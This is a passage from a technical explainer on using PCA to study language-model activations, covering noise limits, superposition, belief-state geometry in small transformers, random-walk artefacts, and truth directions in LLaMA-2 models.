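PCA's directions also lose their meaning when their eigenvalues are equal. In a plane with eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ from PC1 is $\lambda_1\cos^2\theta + \lambda_2\sin^2\theta$. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the variance is the same at every angle, so any perpendicular pair of axes is equally valid. Similarly, when more than two eigenvalues are equal, PCA determines the subspace but not the axes within it. Software still returns one set of axes, which depends on random variation in the sample.

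Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost the same problem. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a small error in the covariance matrix can turn an eigenvector. Suppose the estimated matrix is $C + E$, where $\|E\|$ is the largest amount by which the error matrix $E$ can stretch a vector of length 1. A common form of the bound for the $k$-th component is

$$\sin\theta_k \;\leq\; \frac{2\,\|E\|}{\min(\lambda_{k-1} - \lambda_k,\; \lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})} ,$$

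where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the true and estimated directions. For the first component, only the gap below it counts. A sine can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless once the error is at least half as large as the gap.

If two true eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and sampling adds a spurious covariance of 0.01 between their axes, PC1 turns by about 0.6° and the bound is 0.02. With eigenvalues of 1.01 and 1, the same error turns PC1 by 32°, and the bound is 2, which is too large to be informative.

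A smoothly declining spectrum has this weakness in its tail. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gap after the hundredth is only about 0.0001, so an error of 0.00005 is enough to make the bound useless for that component. In that case, it makes little sense to interpret PC100 on its own or to expect it to match PC100 from a second sample.

The subspace spanned by several components can be reliable even when the individual components are not. *SuperPCA* (Haas, Meier and colleagues, 2026) simulated data with three orthogonal signals plus noise, fixing the strengths of the first and third signals at 75 and 25 and raising the second from 25 to 75. As the second signal approached the first in strength, the sample's PC1 pointed further from the first signal, but the plane spanned by PC1 and PC2 captured that signal accurately throughout.

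Their bound for this case has a short proof. Let $\hat\lambda_1 \geq \hat\lambda_2 \geq \ldots$ be the sample eigenvalues, let $a$ be the sample variance along the true direction, and let $\theta$ be the angle between that direction and the span of the first $r$ sample components. A fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the true direction's squared length lies outside the span, where no direction has a variance above $\hat\lambda_{r+1}$. The rest lies inside, where the variance is at most $\hat\lambda_1$. So

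$$a \leq \hat\lambda_1\cos^2\theta + \hat\lambda_{r+1}\sin^2\theta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sin^2\theta \leq \frac{\hat\lambda_1 - a}{\hat\lambda_1 - \hat\lambda_{r+1}} .$$

If the sample eigenvalues are 10, 9.8 and 4 and $a$ is 9.7, the bound does not restrict the angle between the true direction and PC1, because $0.3/0.2$ is more than 1. For the plane of PC1 and PC2, the bound is $0.3/6$, so the true direction lies within 13° of that plane. Using a larger subspace only helps if there is a gap further down the spectrum. A completely flat spectrum has no gap, so PCA determines no subspace smaller than the whole space.

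### What noise alone looks like

So far the eigenvalues have mostly been the true ones. A sample from a perfectly flat distribution has a sloping spectrum, because some directions have more variance than others by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the slope. For $n$ independent activations in $d$ dimensions, with noise variance $s^2$ in every direction, nearly all non-zero sample eigenvalues fall between

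$$s^2\big(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s^2\big(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\big)^2$$

when $n$ and $d$ are both large.

A real component can go undetected within this range. Haas and colleagues review the detection limit. A component separates from the noise only if the true variance along it, signal and noise together, exceeds $s^2(1 + \sqrt{d/n})$. Below this limit, the corresponding sample component is almost orthogonal to the true direction, so it contains practically none of the signal.

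The table gives the numbers for 4,096 dimensions with a noise variance of 1. A set of true and false statements with one vector per statement could plausibly contain 1,000 activations, and Delisle and Tan computed PC1 from 50,000.

| | 1,000 activations | 50,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue from noise | 9.14 | 1.65 |
| Smallest non-zero eigenvalue from noise | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Eigenvalues of exactly zero, after centring | 3,097 | 0 |
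| Detection limit, signal and noise | 3.02 | 1.29 |
| Detection limit, signal alone | 2.02 | 0.29 |

With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is almost nine times the smallest non-zero one, even when every direction has the same true variance. A gently declining spectrum is therefore no evidence of structure at this sample size. It is no evidence against structure either, since a signal with twice the variance of the noise would not show up in the top component. Detecting a signal with variance $\beta$ takes about $d\,(s^2/\beta)^2$ activations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s^2$ is the noise variance. For a signal with a tenth of the noise variance, that is about 410,000 activations.

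With labels, researchers can find directions that PCA misses at the same sample size. Suppose 500 true and 500 false statements have average activations 2 noise standard deviations apart. The difference contributes a variance of 1, half of what PCA needs to detect it. Subtracting the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones gives a direction whose cosine with the correct one is about 0.44. This direction would have an AUC of about 0.73 on new statements, compared with 0.92 for the correct direction. So a flat spectrum over a thousand statements would be poor evidence that a model doesn't represent truth linearly.

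These limits assume that activations are independent and that noise is equal in every direction. Real activations satisfy neither assumption, so a component must be stronger than the table indicates for PCA to detect it. For example, if tokens within a passage were so similar that the 50,000 activations were equivalent to 391 independent samples, one per passage, the detection limit would rise from 1.29 to 4.24.

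The Marchenko–Pastur law also describes the eigenvalues when feature directions are random instead of optimally packed. If 16,384 independent features with variance $v$ have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the true eigenvalues spread from $v$ to $9v$, even with unlimited data. So a smoothly declining spectrum is also compatible with superposition.

### Texts that use different directions

Pooling activations from different topics can also flatten a spectrum. Suppose there are 100 topics, the activations for each topic vary equally along 10 directions of its own, and all 1,000 directions are orthogonal. If a researcher pools the same number of activations from every topic and subtracts each topic's mean, the result has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, even though the activations from any one text vary along at most 10 directions. A flat pooled spectrum therefore shows that the collection as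 a whole spreads over many dimensions, but not how many dimensions a single text uses.

In the LessWrong post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) tried to measure how many dimensions Llama-3 8B needs for a single text. They stacked the vectors for all tokens and layers of one text into an uncentred matrix and took its singular value decomposition. They then restricted each layer's update to the first $k$ singular directions and searched for the $k$ at which the model gave the text the same probability as before. A short text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the average over four texts was about 64% of the dimensions.

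tailcalled had hoped to separate a shared set of general-purpose dimensions, such as those for grammar, from dimensions specific to each topic. But the overlap between any two of the four subspaces was within about 1% of what random subspaces of the same sizes would have. Two random subspaces that each cover half the dimensions share a quarter of them, for example.

A larger run used 1,291 texts that the model generated without a prompt. Decomposing all their subspaces together gives a rough count of how many texts use each direction. The counts ranged from about 625, or roughly half the texts, to nearly all 1,291. tailcalled took this as evidence that the model has no dimensions reserved for particular domains.

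This seems right for dimensions that only a few of these texts use, but the word "random" in the title is too strong. If the 1,291 subspaces had been independent and random, the counts would have stayed within about 36 of their average, whatever the sizes of the subspaces. The counts actually span a range of more than 600, and some directions were used by almost every text, which suggests shared structure. The small pairwise differences are compatible with this, because a consistent excess overlap of 1% is hard to see in four texts but adds up over a thousand.

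tailcalled calls the work "kind of a null result" from a few days of experimenting and lists several limits. The method lumps all layers together, although a direction could mean different things at different layers. It ranks directions by singular value and not by their effect on the output, and it treats each direction as either used or unused. The generated texts were mostly maths problems, so they were a poor test for domain-specific dimensions in the first place. Superposition is one of the three explanations tailcalled offers. The other two are the mixing of layers and the possibility that the model relies on general methods that apply to every text.

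### When correlated features concentrate the variance

The triangle has a flat spectrum because its features are independent, but real features often aren't. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions, equal variance $v$ and a correlation of 0.5. The eigenvalues are then $1.5v$ and $0.5v$, and PC1 points halfway between the two feature directions, so PCA finds what the features have in common but neither feature separately.

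Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using features they knew in advance. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text and trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct these lists. Overlap between features could help the autoencoders do this. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same chunk, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other.

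With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights each solution needs. A network that treats all overlap as noise needs a direction of length about 1 for every word, so its squared weights total around 10,000. The squared weights total only 200 for a projection onto the 200 leading principal components.

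The clusters came from UMAP, a nonlinear plotting method, so they don't show that PCA would separate the same groups. The evidence for the months of the year comes directly from PCA. Neighbouring months tend to appear together in text, and PCA arranged the months in a circle both in the twelve month columns of the word data and in the twelve directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "summer" lined up with the months they occur with.

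How much of the features' correlation structure appears in the weights depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, a ReLU network with fewer than 6 dimensions reproduced the circle in its weights. With 6 to 10 dimensions it switched to pairs of opposite directions, and with 12 it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction, so the circle no longer appeared in the weights. The activations would still contain the circle, because orthogonal directions preserve the features' correlations, and PCA on the activations could recover it.

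These are small autoencoders trained on word lists, so they only suggest what happens in a language model, but they show that superposition doesn't have to produce a flat spectrum. Prieto and colleagues describe PCA as a form of superposition in which correlated features reinforce each other.

### What equal eigenvalues rule out

Suppose the true covariance matrix of some activations is exactly $\lambda I$ in $d$ dimensions. Any $k$ fixed orthogonal directions then account for exactly $k/d$ of the variance. This rules out a good low-dimensional summary with fixed directions, since keeping 90% of the variance takes 90% of the dimensions. It also rules out a dominant component like the one massive activations produce. The activations occupy all $d$ dimensions geometrically, but the spectrum doesn't show whether later layers use every direction. Untrained models also lack a dominant component,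 so its absence is not evidence that a model has learned to use its space efficiently.

Equal eigenvalues also limit how much variance any single yes-or-no property, including truth, can explain. If a share $a$ of the activations has the property, and the two groups' means differ by a vector $\Delta$, the difference contributes a variance of $a(1-a)\|\Delta\|^2$ along that vector. This can't be more than the shared eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the property explains at most $1/d$ of the total variance, or 0.024% in 4,096 dimensions. A probe can still separate the groups perfectly if the difference between their means accounts for all the variance along $\Delta$.

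The coordinates along any two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, so no linear formula can predict one from the other. They can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. In the triangle, the second coordinate is always 0 when the first is 1, and is about 0.87 or −0.87 when the first is −½.

These conclusions apply only to the layer, texts and preprocessing used to compute the covariance matrix. They are weaker when the sample is finite, because a spectrum that fits the Marchenko–Pastur range rules out only components well above the detection limit. A smoothly declining spectrum rules out even less, since a small fraction of the components can still hold most of the variance.

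## Do the leading components correspond to real structure?

Activations vary a lot along a large component, but the component's size doesn't show what that variation represents. Researchers can check what it represents in small networks trained on artificial data, because the process that generates the data determines what an ideal predictor must track.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

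Many of these tests use hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. One example, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the symbol for its current state with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two symbols with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

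An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state. The best available summary is a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ after each new symbol $z$:

$$b'_j \;\propto\; e_j(z)\sum_i b_i\,T_{ij} ,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $e_j(z)$ is the probability that state $j$ emits $z$. Rescaling makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

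With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, an observer who starts with equal probabilities holds the belief (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) after seeing one A. A second A changes this to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B changes it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

Two sequences that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions about all later symbols, so an ideal predictor needs only the belief. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, every belief is a point in a flat triangle. If a network represents only the belief, and does so linearly, its activations should therefore occupy two dimensions.

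### Transformers trained on Mess3

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers with 64 dimensions to predict the next Mess3 symbol. They ran every sequence of up to ten symbols through each network and applied PCA to the residual stream, once after the attention block and once at the end. The final activations formed a fractal in a triangle, and this fractal closely matched the beliefs from Bayes' rule. The activations after attention formed a different fractal.

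They could predict that one too. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from successive symbols, but an attention block can only add up separate contributions from different positions. The best sum of this form is

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big] ,$$

where $\pi$ is the starting belief and $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the current state $S_d$ from the symbol at position $s$ alone. In Mess3, each symbol's contribution shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ per step. After three As, the sum gives state A a value of 0.83, compared with the correct probability of 0.79. The feed-forward block then bends this first pattern into the correct one.

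The table shows how much of the variance the leading components held.

| $x$ | $\alpha$ | After attention: PC1 | First two | First three | Final: PC1 | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 54.1% | 87.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 46.5% | 88.9% | 98.6% | 49.5% | 76.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 52.7% | 85.2% | 91.7% | 65.0% | 85.9% | 96.9% |
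| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40.7% | 80.3% | 89.1% | 46.0% | 71.0% | 88.6% |

Three components account for over 90% of the variance except when $x = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that oscillation may explain the higher dimension at $x = 0.5$. At that value, the factor $1-3x$ is −0.5, so a symbol's contribution changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so the network needs two heads with opposite contributions to reproduce the alternation.

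The low counts don't quite match the predicted two dimensions, though they look like a success for PCA. Mess3 is symmetric across its three states, so rotating the triangle by 120° leaves the cloud of beliefs unchanged. This symmetry gives the cloud equal variance in every direction of its plane. If the activations contained only an undistorted copy of the beliefs, PC1 and PC2 would each explain 50% of the variance.

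With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the first two components of the attention output hold similar shares of the variance, 46.5% and 42.4%, and the third holds 9.7%. In the final layer of the same network, PC1 holds 49.5%, PC2 27.3% and PC3 21.3%. The similar pair is now PC2 and PC3, which suggests that PC1 encodes something else. This is plausibly the position in the sequence, since the network adds a learned position vector to every symbol.

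The 96.2% in the first row is probably an extreme case of this. When $\alpha = 0.2$, a single symbol moves the belief only half as far as when $\alpha = 0.6$, so the beliefs vary less and any other source accounts for a larger share of the variance. The network could also have produced this figure by stretching the triangle along one direction, but nothing in the task favours a direction. Someone who saw only the spectrum would conclude that this network tracks a single quantity, although an ideal predictor needs two and the plotted activations show a triangle.

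### Five processes at once

A network that models several independent processes could represent its beliefs in two ways that require very different numbers of dimensions. Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walks, which are four-symbol processes whose predictive states also vary in two dimensions. Each combination of five symbols, one from each process, became a single token, giving 432 tokens. The tokens were plain numbers, so they did not show that five processes had generated them.

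A joint code assigns a value to every combination of the five processes' states. Each process has a three-dimensional state space, so this takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. A factored code keeps a separate two-dimensional belief for each process, which takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. If the processes are independent, the factored code loses no information, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint belief.

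Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the trained network's activations, but this doesn't show which of these codes the network uses. Regression would also have succeeded with a joint code, because each separate belief is a sum of joint probabilities. The two codes have different spectra, but the difference is visible only with a high enough variance threshold.

A smaller case with two independent two-state processes shows why. Let $a$ be the difference between the probabilities of the first process's states, and $b$ the same for the second. The four joint probabilities are $\tfrac14(1 \pm a \pm b \pm ab)$, which vary along three orthogonal directions with coordinates proportional to $a$, $b$ and $ab$. If $a$ and $b$ have mean zero and variance 0.25, then $ab$ has variance 0.0625, and the three directions account for 44%, 44% and 11% of the total variance. Reaching 85% of the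 variance takes two components for either code, while reaching 95% takes three for the joint code and still two for the factored code.

Shai and colleagues used a threshold of 95%. At that threshold, the predicted number of components for the five processes is 135 with the joint code and 10 with the factored code. The trained network's count levelled off at 11.

The main network had only 120 dimensions, so it couldn't have reached 135 with any code. The more convincing evidence comes from networks with 480 dimensions, which had enough dimensions for the full joint code and still used a factored one.

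The count started at about 100 in the untrained network, dropped below 10 early in training, and then rose to 11 as the activations settled into the predicted shape. A count taken at the lowest point would have missed some of the beliefs the network later represented.

Shai and colleagues tested whether the five beliefs had separate directions by varying one process at a time while holding the others fixed. They subtracted the mean for each fixed setting and applied PCA to the rest. After training, the component counts for the five processes summed to 14, while the pooled data needed 12 components. These numbers would be equal if the five subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces still overlapped a little. The overlap between processes fell sharply only for the first two components of each, the number the theory predicts.

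The token embeddings had about 12 singular values well above zero, which matches the number of dimensions needed to distinguish the symbols within each process. A process with three symbols needs two dimensions and one with four needs three, so three processes of the first kind and two of the second need $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$. Different pairs of components separated the symbols of different processes, although PCA used no information about the processes.

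Shai and colleagues also replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated and the factored code loses information. At every noise level, up to half of all tokens, the count still fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. With more noise, it rose again later as the networks learned some of the correlations. A count of 10 can therefore reflect a simplification that the network learns first, even when ideal prediction needs more dimensions.

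The clean component count is also partly specific to transformers. A recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and carries a single state forward, needed about 10 components when it had 32 dimensions but about 16 when it had 64. Regression still recovered all five two-dimensional beliefs, but someone who didn't already know about them would not have inferred them from a count of 16.

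### Belief states in a pretrained model

Pretrained language models can also predict symbols from a hidden Markov model when the sequence appears in their prompt, even though they never trained on that process. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for the ideal observer's belief state in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 dimensions. At each layer they projected the activations onto the top $k$ principal components and fitted a linear probe to predict the belief state from them. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the belief state's variance that it predicts in new sequences.

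In tests on nine processes with four hidden states each, the probes kept improving noticeably until they used about 64 to 128 components, even though a belief over four states varies in only three dimensions. They needed fewer components for processes with little randomness and more when the symbols gave less reliable information about the state.

Probes that used few components did worst in the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the belief is spread over many components there and is more concentrated in the leading ones in early and late layers. Massive activations may contribute, since they can take up PC1 in the middle of a network. But losing one component to them can't explain why probes need dozens of components to recover a three-dimensional belief.

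A simpler process with three states gave a similar result. With nine components, the probe did well in layers 0–3 and 20–26. With 243 components, it recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. A plot of the recovered beliefs showed the expected fractal triangle, but the plot was noisy even where $R^2$ was high.

These results limit what we can conclude from the small transformers. In a network that only tracks Mess3, there is little besides the belief to fill the leading components. In a pretrained model, the top 64 components contain most of the information about the belief, but that doesn't mean any one of them represents the belief. The difference between 3 and 64 also shows that the number of components a probe needs can be a poor estimate of the dimension of what it predicts.

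Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by replacing part of an activation with the corresponding part from another sequence, a method called patching. Patching only the top eight components was enough to move the prediction towards the one implied by the other sequence's belief. This worked for two processes, one with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, the other with quickly changing states and clear symbols.

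Patching failed at some layers where the probe succeeded. For the process with noisy symbols, the probe already had a high $R^2$ in layers 0–2, but even replacing the whole activation at the final position had little effect on the output, presumably because later attention blocks can collect the evidence again from earlier positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sequences less well, the probe also scored highly, but patching failed entirely.

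Even where patching works, the model may not compute the ideal belief. Dai and colleagues compared several algorithms and found the strongest overall causal effect for one that learns to predict from a short window of recent symbols. They conclude that the model uses this kind of approximation instead of optimal Bayesian inference. The approximation's predictions often resemble the ideal observer's, so a probe for one can detect the other. The triangle is real structure in the activations, but we can't tell from its shape which algorithm produced it.

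### Components for in-context tasks

In ordinary language tasks, researchers don't know the correct geometry in advance, so they have to choose a quantity to compare the components with. Lee and Vijayan did this with their word-pair prompts, which each contained five worked examples and a final question. The six tasks were antonyms, synonyms, capitals of countries, French translations, the companies behind products, and the sports of famous athletes. For each of the 30 leading components, they tested whether an answer word's coordinate was a linear function of two others:

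$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma ,$$

where $q$ is the coordinate of the question word and $s$ that of the separator between them, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants.

They then averaged the three highest $R^2$ values for each model and task. These averages ranged from 0.65 for French translation in Gemma 3 27B to 0.99 for several tasks in the Pythia and GPT-NeoX models. When they shuffled the answers among the examples, the averages fell to 0.01–0.02.

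The best components for a task may not be the ones with the most variance. Lee and Vijayan take the leading 30 components as candidates and rank them by $R^2$. In GPT-NeoX-20B, for instance, component 9 fitted the antonym task well across many layers. Among these 30, the order by variance indicates little about relevance to the task.

The shuffled control rules out a chance fit, but a high $R^2$ could still reflect only position in the prompt. If a component's coordinate rises from the start of the prompt to the end, an answer would have nearly the same coordinate as the question word just before it, and $R^2$ would be close to 1 without any link between a country and its capital. Shuffling answers between the first and fifth examples would destroy this match too, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation. A stricter control would shuffle only among answers in the same position, such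 as the third answer of every prompt.

In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced each answer with a separator letter or line break from the same prompt, and $R^2$ again fell to about 0. This result makes it less likely that the components only identify the prompt, but the control doesn't test for a steady rise unless the replacement comes from the same place as the answer. Their plots also show questions, separators and answers in separate clusters, but these clusters could reflect the prompt's format as easily as its meaning.

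They also changed the last separator's activation at five layers, in four of the models and on three of the tasks. Changes along the three components with the highest $R^2$ altered the answer in 96–100% of prompts in Pythia-12B, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J-6B. As a control, equally large changes along the three components with the lowest $R^2$ altered it in 1–25%. In Gemma, changes along the highest-$R^2$ components altered 70% of answers about sports and 72% about capitals, but only 9% about companies, close to the 6% from the control.

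This is good evidence that the selected components matter to the output in most of these cases. It is weaker evidence for the proposed vector arithmetic, because the test counts any changed answer. If the arithmetic is right, a well-chosen change should produce a particular new answer, such as the capital of a different country.

### Waves and arches from smooth sequences

PCA can also produce regular patterns that look like evidence of a mechanism but arise only because the activations change smoothly along a natural order, such as successive tokens or layers. These patterns can appear when a researcher plots the activations' coordinates along the components in that order.

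A random walk shows the effect most clearly. The walk starts at the origin of a 4,096-dimensional space and takes 99 steps in independent random directions, which gives $n = 100$ positions. No direction is special, but we can still work out what PCA finds.

Let $D$ be the matrix that turns the $n$ positions into the $n-1$ steps between them. If each coordinate of a step has variance 1, the expected inner products between the centred positions are

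$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_c X_c^{\top}\big] = d\,(D^{\top}D)^{+} ,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts every non-zero eigenvalue and leaves zeros alone. The eigenvectors of $D^{\top}D$ with non-zero eigenvalues are cosines:

$$u_k(t) \propto \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}\Big), \qquad \text{with eigenvalue } 2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{n} \approx \Big(\frac{\pi k}{n}\Big)^2 .$$

These eigenvectors describe how the coordinate along each component changes with position. Inverting the eigenvalues and dividing by their total gives the explained variance:

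$$\text{share}_k \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2} .$$

In a random walk through 4,096 dimensions, PC1 holds about 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%. Six components are enough to reach 90%, although the walk has no preferred direction. Over the length of the sequence, PC1 traces half a wave, PC2 a full wave, and PC3 one and a half.

The plot of PC2 against PC1 is an arch. PC2's wave has half the height of PC1's, so the coordinates are $p_1 = c\cos\theta$ and $p_2 = \tfrac{c}{2}\cos 2\theta$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, they satisfy

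$$p_2 = \frac{p_1^2}{c} - \frac{c}{2} ,$$

which is a parabola. It would be easy to mistake this for a path that leaves a starting region, passes through a turning point and comes back along PC2.

The residual stream has a similar structure across layers, because every layer adds an update to the previous vector. If the 32 updates in Llama 3.1 8B were independent and equally long, PC1 and PC2 would explain about 76% of the variance along a text's path through the network, and the path would form an arch. Real updates differ in length and partly cancel, so the arch won't be an exact parabola. Since independent updates can produce a smooth, low-dimensional path through the layers, such a path is not by itself evidence of a coordinated computation.

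Principal components can look like waves even when the activations don't drift. If the similarity between two activations depends only on how far apart they are in a long sequence, the eigenvectors are close to sines and cosines, whatever the activations encode. If the sequence is a closed cycle, the sine and cosine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

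Prieto and colleagues found that the months form a circle in word data. Any similarity between months that falls off smoothly around the year can produce such a circle, so the shape alone doesn't show that a network calculates with angles.

### Controls for artificial waves

To build a control, a researcher has to shuffle the steps between successive activations and add them up again into a new path. Shuffling the activations themselves leaves the components and the arch unchanged, because PCA ignores the order of its rows, and only the labels along the arch move. A stricter control gives each step a random direction but keeps its length, which also removes any overall drift. If these artificial paths produce the same waves and variance shares as the real one, the pattern needs no further explanation.

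Another simple test is to cut the sequence in half and rerun PCA. On a random walk, PC1 again traces half a wave over the shorter sequence, so the apparent period halves, whereas a real rhythm that repeats every 20 tokens keeps that period.

Running PCA on the steps removes the effect of adding them up. The steps of a random walk have equal true variance in every direction, so their spectrum should slope only as much as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. A strong enough rhythm confined to a few directions should still stand out.

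Testing the components on new texts can show whether a wave comes from one text's random drift. If it does, a second text's coordinates along the same components won't follow it. When the coordinates do follow the wave, both texts share the path, but its wave shape could still come from smoothness. Testing for that requires a comparison with equally smooth artificial paths.

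## In which layers do linear truth directions appear?

True and false statements about simple facts usually become linearly separable between the early and middle layers of a language model. The exact layer depends on the kind of statement, which token's activation the researcher reads, and how they pick the best layer. A direction that works for one set of statements can appear several layers before one that works for others.

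### Curated true and false statements

Much of this work goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some earlier probes had failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that they had learned something that merely correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore built sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each set used one topic and one template. In other sets, they negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

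To remove shortcuts, they drew the wrong countries in the false statements about cities with the same frequency as those countries had in the true ones, so an ending such as "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. In the "and" statements, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, independently of the other, so the whole statement is true half the time.

A model might also represent how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. In the affirmative sets, truth correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. In the negated sets, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual texts that ended in either a very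 likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on sets where probable statements tend to be false, so the truth probes can't be detecting only probability.

### Locating the information by patching

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide which activations to examine. Their prompt had two labelled examples, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true. They copied the activation at each token position and layer, one at a time, from the true prompt into the false one, and measured how much each change raised the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE".

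In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect:

- activations at the city's name, in the early layers;
- activations at the statement's last word and its full stop, further up;
- activations at the end of the prompt, where the model's output matrix already turns them into words like "true".

The second group is at the last word and the full stop, which are identical in both prompts, so attention must have carried the difference there from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these activations store the truth of the whole statement. Patching alone doesn't establish this, because an activation that only recorded "the city is Toronto" could also change the answer if later layers made the comparison. The 7B model showed the same pattern, while the 70B model showed it for cities but not for Spanish words.

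### Truth in the top two components

For PCA, Marks and Tegmark used activations at the full stop from the last layer of the second group (layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B). This time they gave the model each statement alone, with no examples or question. They centred each set and plotted its top two components. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. In the 13B model, PC1 of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other sets, including less tidy ones from earlier research.

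Truth appears in the top components here because the statements differ in little else. Suppose half the statements are true, and the mean activations of the true and false statements are 4 units apart. Truth then contributes a variance of 4. If every other direction has a variance of at most 2, as it might when the statements share one template and one topic, truth is PC1.

If we pool six such sets on different topics, with equal numbers of statements, and each topic's mean is 10 units from every other topic's mean in directions unrelated to truth, the differences between topics produce five components with a variance of about 8.3 each. Truth drops to PC6, although the model represents it exactly as before. Subtracting each topic's own mean removes these five components and returns truth to PC1, so it matters that Marks and Tegmark centred each set separately.

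They made two design choices because other features can easily dominate the top components. They limited the comparisons to numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because with smaller numbers the top components mostly represented the numbers' size. They also took activations at the full stop instead of the statement's last word, where the top components sometimes just grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China". Their plots therefore show that truth is a large source of variation when little else varies, but they give no reason to expect truth among the leading components of ordinary text.

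### From opposed to aligned

Marks and Tegmark also plotted the top principal components of LLaMA-2-13B's activations layer by layer. In the earliest layers, these components did not separate true statements from false ones. The separation appeared quickly in the early-middle layers, and the plots then changed little until the late-middle layers. For statements joined by "and", the separation appeared later. They suggest that the model moves from surface features to more abstract ones across its layers, which would explain the delay, because the truth of "A and B" depends on the truth of A and of B.

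In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the one for negated city statements. In later layers the two directions became orthogonal, and eventually they aligned.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One is truth itself. The other could be how closely the city and the country are associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and against it in "Paris is not in France". Suppose the two features have orthogonal directions, and that going from false to true shifts an affirmative statement by $a$ along the truth direction and by $b$ along the association direction. A negated statement then shifts by $a$ and $-b$. The cosine between the two shifts is

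$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2} .$$

When the model represents only association, $a$ is zero and the cosine is −1. The cosine is zero when both features are equally strong, and it approaches 1 as truth becomes dominant. The gradual rotation can therefore happen while both directions stay fixed, as one fades and the other grows.

A similar change occurs with model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, the top components grouped the number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones for both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. Probes also transferred better in the two bigger models, where those trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified over 95% of the unrelated Spanish word statements. With only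 three models from one family, we can't say at what size the change happens.

### Probing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B

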